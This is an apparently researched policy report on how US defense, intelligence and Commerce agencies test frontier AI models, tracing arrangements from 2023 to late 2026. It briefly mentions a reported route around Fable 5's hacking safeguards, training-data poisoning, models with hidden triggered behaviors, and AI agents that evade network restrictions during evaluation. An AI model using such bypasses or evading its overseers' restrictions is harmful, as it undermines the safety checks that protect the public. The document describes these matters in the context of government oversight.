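# The role of the Defense Department and intelligence agencies in testing frontier AI models

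## How defense agencies entered AI model testing, 2023 to 2024

Several United States government agencies share the work of testing the most capable AI models for dangers to national security. The Commerce Department has dealt with the companies and led the unclassified tests, while the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department have contributed classified knowledge about hacking and weapons. Until 2026, Commerce led the arrangement and the defense and intelligence agencies were its partners. An executive order in June 2026 then let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models need special review. The NSA, which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

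A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders test such a model before its developer releases it. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or do harm, for instance by getting it to give weapons advice it would normally refuse to give. Refusals make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

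Officials have worried about attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model or the corruption of its training data, and about people using AI systems to attack other targets. The NSA began working to protect AI systems in 2023. A year later, the president assigned it to measure how much a model could help an attacker.

### The Commerce Department's center

The companies' main contact in Washington is a center inside NIST that has had three names, the first of which was the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden administration set it up as part of the October 2023 executive order on AI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said it focused on advanced AI, especially frontier models, in an interview that the think tank CSIS cites in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.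 It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its second name (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the center was still part of NIST and still industry's primary point of contact for testing.

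The center's third name comes from President Trump's executive order to call AI "super intelligence" across the government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with that order. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST now titles CAISI's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center still leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

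### The NSA's AI Security Center

On September 28, 2023, General Paul Nakasone, who then headed the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, announced an AI Security Center in a talk at the National Press Club in Washington. The center would bring the NSA's AI security activities into one office and work with companies, national laboratories, universities, other agencies and some foreign partners, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023). Nakasone placed it in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already offered security services to defense contractors.

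The center's job was to secure AI used by the government and its suppliers. Nakasone named two groups of users, the owners of national security systems (the government's computer systems for intelligence, military command and classified work) and the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the military). According to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), a recent NSA study had found that the agency needed to pay more attention to securing AI because both groups were buying and building it. Nakasone expected adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in those systems. He also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI.

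Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." A saboteur might attack a system by slipping false examples into its training data, tricking the finished model into a harmful action, or getting it to disclose a secret. Nakasone did not give the center the separate job of deciding whether a company's next model would make hackers more dangerous. The closest he came was listing "evaluation methodology" among the things it would help develop, which in that context seems to have meant ways of checking the AI that the military and its contractors wanted to adopt.

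The center's published work fits this defensive purpose. Its first unclassified guidance, in 2024, covered the secure deployment of AI systems (Federal News Network, *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization*, 2024). In October 2026, the NSA, the Commerce center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others issued ten practices for organizations whose AI agents get around network restrictions, move sensitive data or break into systems without authorization during training or evaluation (NSA, 2026). This guidance comes closer to model testing, but it explains how to run a test safely without specifying what a model has to do to fail one.

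### The division of labor in NSM-25

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, gave the NSA its testing assignment on October 24, 2024. Section 3.3 assigned AISI to lead unclassified testing and gave classified testing to the agencies that held the relevant secrets. The table lists as dates the deadlines that were set in days from the signing.

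| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build rapid classified testing of models' offensive cyber abilities | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Seek to build rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risks, both classified and unclassified | February 21, 2025 |
| AISI | Pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
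| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI, in consultation with the Defense Department | Draw up a roadmap for classified tests of chemical and biological threats | May 22, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | July 21, 2025 |

AISI was to test models before release for their ability to help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, to carry out malicious behavior on their own, and to automate the development of other models with such abilities. Its voluntary testing was also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Biden excluded only nuclear risk entirely from AISI's responsibilities.

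The NSA's assignment was much narrower. It had 120 days to build a way to test, quickly and systematically, whether a model could "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats." The tests would measure how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NSA would be examining models as possible weapons, a departure from the center's original job of protecting AI systems. The deadline fell a month after Biden left office, so the work would have to continue under a president who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

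Biden gave more detailed instructions for nuclear testing. The Energy Department was to maintain computing facilities where testers could use restricted nuclear data and classified threat information. It would also write automated tests and update them regularly, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out the legal and technical means of moving companies' models into these facilities. It then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at a suitable classification level. Testers would examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that might bring out abilities the ordinary version does not show.

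For chemical and biological threats, Biden asked only for a plan and a pilot. The plan was meant, among other things, to keep anyone from mistaking the evaluations for offensive weapons development. This problem is peculiar to such work because a realistic test of whether a model can help design a pathogen looks to outsiders much like designing one.

Several rules tied the classified testers to Commerce:

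- Any agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.
- If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would be the primary channel for telling the developer.
- AISI had to report to the president at least once a year on its own findings and on those that others had shared with it.

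If the NSA found that a model was alarmingly good at hacking, a Commerce office would normally tell the company. This arrangement spared developers from dealing with half a dozen agencies at once. Section 3.3 gave neither the intelligence agencies nor anyone else in the government a direct say over commercial releases, because all testing of companies' models was voluntary. Even AISI's target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation."

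Under Biden's NSM-25, agencies could still test systems, even before public release, to decide whether to buy them. The agency that wanted to use a model for national security, rather than AISI, was responsible for judging whether it was suitable. These decisions gave the Pentagon itself, as distinct from the NSA, its strongest reason to test commercial models. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

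### What Congress put into law

Congress was writing its own charter for the AI Security Center in the same months, and at first it planned a testing role for the center. The June 2024 bill, preserved in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have had the center run a subsidized test bed where company and university researchers could study companies' proprietary models in a secure environment, with the vendors' consent. Other federal agencies could have used the test bed at cost. The center's functions would also have included coordinating with AISI.

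None of that survived when Congress folded the intelligence authorization into the annual defense act, which became law on December 23, 2024 (GovInfo, 2025). AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* leaves the center two specific functions. The center develops guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence," the law's term for techniques that probe or manipulate an AI system to subvert it, and promotes secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and defense contractors. The law also allows any other functions the NSA director considers appropriate.

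These duties are close to those Nakasone had announced 15 months earlier. Two months after Biden told the NSA to test models for offensive cyber ability, Congress gave the center a permanent basis without mentioning that testing. The third clause is probably broad enough to cover the testing, but the duty to test came from a presidential memorandum, which the next president withdrew.

The law gave the NSA director 90 days to establish the center formally and bars the director from closing it for three years, until December 23, 2027. To close it after that, the director must report the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months in advance.

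The center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. Its mission on the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page is nearly word for word the one from 2023, with "SI" in place of "AI," and still covers national security systems and the defense industrial base. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that in September 2026 the NSA was reorganizing itself into five "mission centers," one of them for AI, and that the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. Section 6504 places the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center by name, so abolishing the Collaboration Center would raise a legal question as well as an administrative one.

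### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, less than a month after Biden signed NSM-25, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a standing group to coordinate the agencies' work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a way to implement the memorandum. AISI chaired the taskforce. The Defense Department's founding representatives included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that promotes, buys and assesses AI for the military. The Department of Homeland Security was represented by CISA, and the Department of Health and Human Services by the National Institutes of Health.

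The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories that the department brought to the taskforce, including the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

The group covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and could add other subjects. Section 3.3 of NSM-25 assigns no agency to test for conventional military capabilities. Each member agreed to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises. Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist at one member laboratory, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, expected to evaluate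 models before their deployment, according to PNNL (2024).

TRAINS's prospects looked poor when it was founded. Trump had just won the election and intended to repeal the executive order behind AISI, which left the institute's future in doubt, as Defense One observed in *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*. TRAINS survived both the change of president and AISI's renaming as CAISI. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still described CAISI as the government's central hub for model testing and TRAINS as the group it leads. The slides list the same departments and agencies as in 2024, with Defense now appearing as "DoW," for its secondary name, Department of War. On May 4, 2026, NIST added a note to the founding announcement saying that participants came from more than ten agencies, but it did not name the new ones. Some of the growth may reflect how agencies are counted,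 since counting CISA or the CDAO as a separate agency brings the founders alone close to ten.

The taskforce's output is harder to establish. No published test, benchmark or method carries its name. NIST's list of the Commerce center's publications, which runs from 2024 to late 2026, includes assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, joint work with Britain's AI institute and several papers on how to evaluate models. The summaries on that list don't credit any of the work to TRAINS.

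That is only weak evidence that the taskforce has been idle, because one of the three goals in the March 2026 slides is to pass findings to national security agencies for their own missions, and such findings would rarely reach the public. In May 2026 NIST wrote that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Staff from the NSA or the CDAO may therefore have helped with tests that CAISI published as its own, but NIST has not said which ones. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the members followed through on the benchmarks and joint exercises they promised in 2024.

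## The Pentagon as buyer and tester, July 2025 to May 2026

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department hired four frontier AI companies to build prototypes for the military. Its AI office, the CDAO, signed with OpenAI in June and announced matching agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14, each worth up to $200 million. As a customer, the Pentagon now had reasons for testing models that were different from the public's.

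### What the agreements committed the government to

A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, but the government commits far less at the outset. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the ceiling, when it signed with OpenAI, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same figure for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. By elimination, xAI must have signed through AIQ Phase.

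The $800 million total assumed that the CDAO would exercise every option on all four agreements, which was not guaranteed, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had obligated only about $2.0 million to OpenAI, though it had extended the agreement by a year to June 2027, according to the public contract record (HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*). That record might not include classified spending.

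All four deals were prototype "other transaction agreements." Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding arrangements for funding research and prototypes without all the rules that govern ordinary contracts. They suit a buyer who wants to find out whether a technology works, so a signed agreement is not evidence that anyone in the government has tested the model.

CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows," in which software carries out a chain of tasks instead of only answering questions. It did not mention safety testing. OpenAI described its share as a pilot covering health care for service members, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and to work with defense experts on how adversaries might use AI.

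The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives more detail, drawing on more than 400 heavily redacted pages obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Pentagon could brief the companies on threats and operations and give them sets of benchmark questions for military uses. In return, the companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed, comment on its AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through.

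### Testing for the buyer and testing for the public

Very little of the published contract language deals with testing. All four companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to warn the Pentagon about dangers their next models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. Forecasting, even when done well, does not require anyone to test the model by running it and measuring what it does.

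One OpenAI document does list testing among the things OpenAI would deliver. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes the item as "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models," meaning models built for national security work with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase about refusals. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted that and said it was not final. The update that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, for use on classified networks, keeps the testing heading, but the Pentagon redacted everything under it.

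OpenAI published part of the February agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published clause cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before deployment. The clause restates a duty the Pentagon already had. The testing is meant to ensure that a system performs as intended.

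None of these terms covers whether a model would endanger the public once its developer released it. A military buyer wants to know whether a system does a particular job reliably, and checking this is usually called acceptance testing. The tests that Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned to the NSA and the Commerce Department's center were meant to measure how much a model could help someone do harm. The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model that invents a drug dose while summarizing a patient's record should fail acceptance testing at a military hospital, even if it would give a terrorist no help. A military cyber unit may want to buy a model that quickly finds vulnerabilities in foreign networks, but that same ability would worry an evaluator at Commerce.

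### What the Pentagon has tested

The Pentagon had already finished some red-teaming pilots to find vulnerabilities and biases in AI, as Biometric Update noted in its coverage of the contracts. The CDAO announced the results of one, on military medicine, in January 2025. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran that pilot with the military's health agencies. More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts tested three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

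This was an early form of acceptance testing, in which the people who would use the tools looked for ways they might fail. The 800 findings aren't an error rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many attempts the testers made, and people hunting for failures find more of them than ordinary users do. The pilot also tested medical uses, so its results don't show how well the same models would analyze intelligence or plan an operation.

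An independent Pentagon office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether the department's systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025, a few weeks before the OpenAI award, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf saw the cut as a sign that the department wanted AI quickly, without the rigorous checks it had applied to new technology since the 1980s. The office tests far more than AI, so the cut alone does not show how much AI testing the Pentagon lost.

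Congress pushed in the opposite direction with the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1533 directs the department to set up a team from across its offices to assess the AI models it uses. The team was due by June 2026, and a common framework for the assessments is due a year later. Like the medical pilot, this is testing by a buyer. It covers the models the department uses and does not limit what a company may release to everyone else.

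It is unclear whether the CDAO tested the four companies' models before signing. A defense official told DefenseScoop only that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping, and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should have said that the department would work with the companies on testing. He believed that confidence in a model has to come from both the companies' own results and tests the government can run itself. The government could do much more if it had a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them.

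Khlaaf argued that models need testing even before they are used in experiments. A model fine-tuned on military data can leak that data to people who study its answers, and a model that someone has tampered with may have a hidden behavior that only a particular situation triggers.

The official's answer seems reasonable for a real experiment on harmless data, if the testing comes before anyone relies on the results. But according to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that U.S. Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification." An acceptance test for that job would need to measure how often the model misidentifies targets, and no such figure is public.

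### The dispute with Anthropic

By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over what the military could do with the company's Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

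President Trump responded by ordering the government to stop using Claude, with six months to phase it out, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract and its technical safeguards would still prevent the models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

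On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to shut a supplier out of its systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts disagreed:

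- In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, who had earlier blocked parts of the government's action temporarily, held one designation illegal. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation," according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
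- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The Pentagon could therefore go on removing Claude and keep contractors from using it on defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case,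 because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. Testing the current version of Claude could not settle that concern, because it was about a later version. Khlaaf had raised a similar problem in 2025, after xAI changed the standing instructions for its Grok model and Grok began praising Hitler. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the ability to nudge a model this way gives companies far too much control over military systems.

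The same worry applies to other companies besides Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards under the February agreement, including software filters that it runs and can update. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement while treating Anthropic's possible changes to Claude as a security risk. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or its disagreement with Anthropic may have been over who decides what the military can do. I lean toward the second explanation because the dispute began over contract terms, not anything a tester had found in Claude.

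By the summer of 2026 the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had obtained exceptions to the ban on Anthropic's models and was experimenting with Mythos. Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* relays a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute over export controls.

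Although OpenAI had reached a deal, it at first had weaker ties to the NSA than the company without one. On March 2 OpenAI announced that the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement before they could use its services.

The NSA's experiments come closer than the Pentagon's other work to combining the two kinds of test. An agency that tries a model against foreign networks learns whether the model is useful to its own hackers and something about what it could do for enemy hackers. The reporting does not show that the NSA passed any such findings to Anthropic or the Commerce Department, or that they affected a decision about release.

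### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was expanding its testing on the public's behalf. CAISI, the department's testing center, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let it evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward and do related research. xAI was by then part of SpaceX, which had just won a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on May 1. The same corporate group therefore had new agreements both to supply the military and to have its models tested by Commerce.

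NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a substantial amount of work for a voluntary program. But NIST did not list the evaluations, so readers cannot tell from the total how many models CAISI examined, how long it had with each, or how often developers made changes because of its findings.

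CAISI often tested models with their safeguards reduced or removed, whereas OpenAI said publicly in February that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. CAISI's results may therefore not apply to the product the military uses, and an acceptance test of that product may miss abilities that its safeguards hide.

The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording means only that such tests are possible. In classified facilities, evaluators could use the defense and intelligence agencies' secret knowledge of how real attackers work, which could not go into an ordinary benchmark.

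Defense staff may join these evaluations or comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, but NIST did not say how many do or whether they had worked on any of the 40. It also did not give defense officials a say in whether a company could release a model.

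## The NSA's part in deciding which models need review, June to December 2026

President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in reviewing commercial models before release four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, three days later. The NSA's influence has grown since then, but the two best-documented restrictions on releases came from the Commerce Department and the White House.

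### Who designs the tests and who decides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the category "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Trump gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build classified benchmarks, set the threshold and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

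| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework | Treasury secretary, NSA director (for the Defense Department), CISA director (for Homeland Security) | National cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, Commerce secretary (through NIST's director) |
| Make the "determination" on coverage | NSA director | National cyber director, the science and technology assistant, CISA director, others from the Defense Department as appropriate |

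Commerce therefore has a say in the design through NIST, but Trump left it off the list of those the NSA director consults about coverage. He also left off Treasury, which is involved up to that point. The director may ask CAISI's evaluators for their views but is not required to.

The wording of the director's power is ambiguous. The agencies are to "determine the threshold" and share assessments with developers as appropriate, and the director is then to make "such a determination." Taken literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Defense One took it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote in a June 30 letter that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides when to share the assessments. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on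 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Budd's reading would leave the NSA with much less power, but it fits the wording less well, since "determine" appears in the clause about the threshold. The difference between the other two readings matters less in practice, because whoever sets the threshold on a secret test largely decides which models meet it.

The three agencies are formally equal, but much of the technical work was always likely to fall to the NSA. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, and Treasury's expertise is in finance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provided no new money and left open who would do which technical jobs.

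The benchmarks also measure only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered if its hacking ability were mediocre, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

### The 30-day window

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

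If a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027, government access could start on January 30. If the public release followed on April 15, the government would have had access 75 days before the public. Trump set no minimum period for government access and no interval between the partner and public releases.

Press accounts often count the 30 days back from the wrong event. Fortune (2026) described government access "for up to 30 days before broader release," and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* uses "wider release," which most readers would take to mean release to the public. On that reading, the government in the example would not get the model until March 16, about two weeks after the trusted partners.

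An earlier draft of the order, from May, gave the NSA, Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models for cybersecurity and national security concerns, according to CyberScoop. Trump postponed the signing hours before the White House was due to announce it. At the start of May, officials had been discussing another plan, which would have required the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The final order doesn't include that requirement, and its review window is a third as long as the earlier draft's.

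Section 3 ends by specifying that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not ban agencies from restricting releases under other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers they already have under those laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary program could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

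### What NSPM-11 adds

NSPM-11 is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It also rescinded Biden's NSM-25, including the rule that agencies share their test results with the Commerce Department, and did not replace that rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention Commerce or NIST.

Trump extended the protective work of the NSA's AI Security Center, first meant for the military and its suppliers, to frontier AI companies. The NSA director, working through the center, and the heads of Defense, Energy and national intelligence were to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3, 2026. The main aim is to protect American AI from theft, including by "malicious distillation attacks," in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming, help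 with vetting employees and shared research.

By the same date, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security systems. Judging by the description, these methods would help the government more in buying AI than in judging whether a commercial model is dangerous. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, so the lack of a published version would not mean that the NSA missed the deadline. The October guidance from the NSA and CAISI covers how to run evaluations safely and does not replace these methods.

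The test range is further off. Trump asked for a roadmap by September 3 that should include "an AI test range for national security use cases," subject to funding. The request is only for a plan, and it doesn't specify who would run the range or whether companies' unreleased models would be tested there.

The NSA could in principle keep testing a company's models after the Pentagon had otherwise stopped doing business with it. The memorandum requires officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or change a military AI system without the government's approval. But agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements."

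### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. A footnote in Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) confirms that this article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow," is the original source for the halt. According to Gizmodo's account of the article, publication was paused while agencies carried out the executive order, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

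The article also described a disagreement inside the administration over the order, which some officials thought gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly that published findings help companies and researchers, for example by warning them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

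The pause lasted longer than the 60 days that Trump had set for the work. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research." The center had put its name to the October guidance with the NSA, but that guidance contains no findings about particular models, which the officials reportedly wanted to keep from the public.

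### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed an export control that barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

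Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is a first-hand account from an interested party. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards only verbally. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) traced the concern to a report from Amazon.

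The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with Britain's AI institute and private testers, so a lack of early access did not cause the ban. A finding that arrived after release seems to have prompted it, and a 30-day review beforehand might not have produced that finding.

Commerce restored about 100 organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. Parts of the NSA also lost access under the ban, which is some reason to doubt that the agency was behind it.

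On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was starting the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default." An unnamed source told Axios that the officials who made the request worked for Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices. The Axios article, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described the request as the government's first to an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

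CAISI did the further testing, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light," a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

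That is a correct description of section 3. But Commerce had just taken the models of OpenAI's rival Anthropic off the market, so OpenAI had an obvious reason not to treat a request as optional. This may not be the whole explanation, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

Officials handled both cases before the new review process was due to be in place. None of these accounts names the NSA as the agency that wanted a model restricted.

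### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

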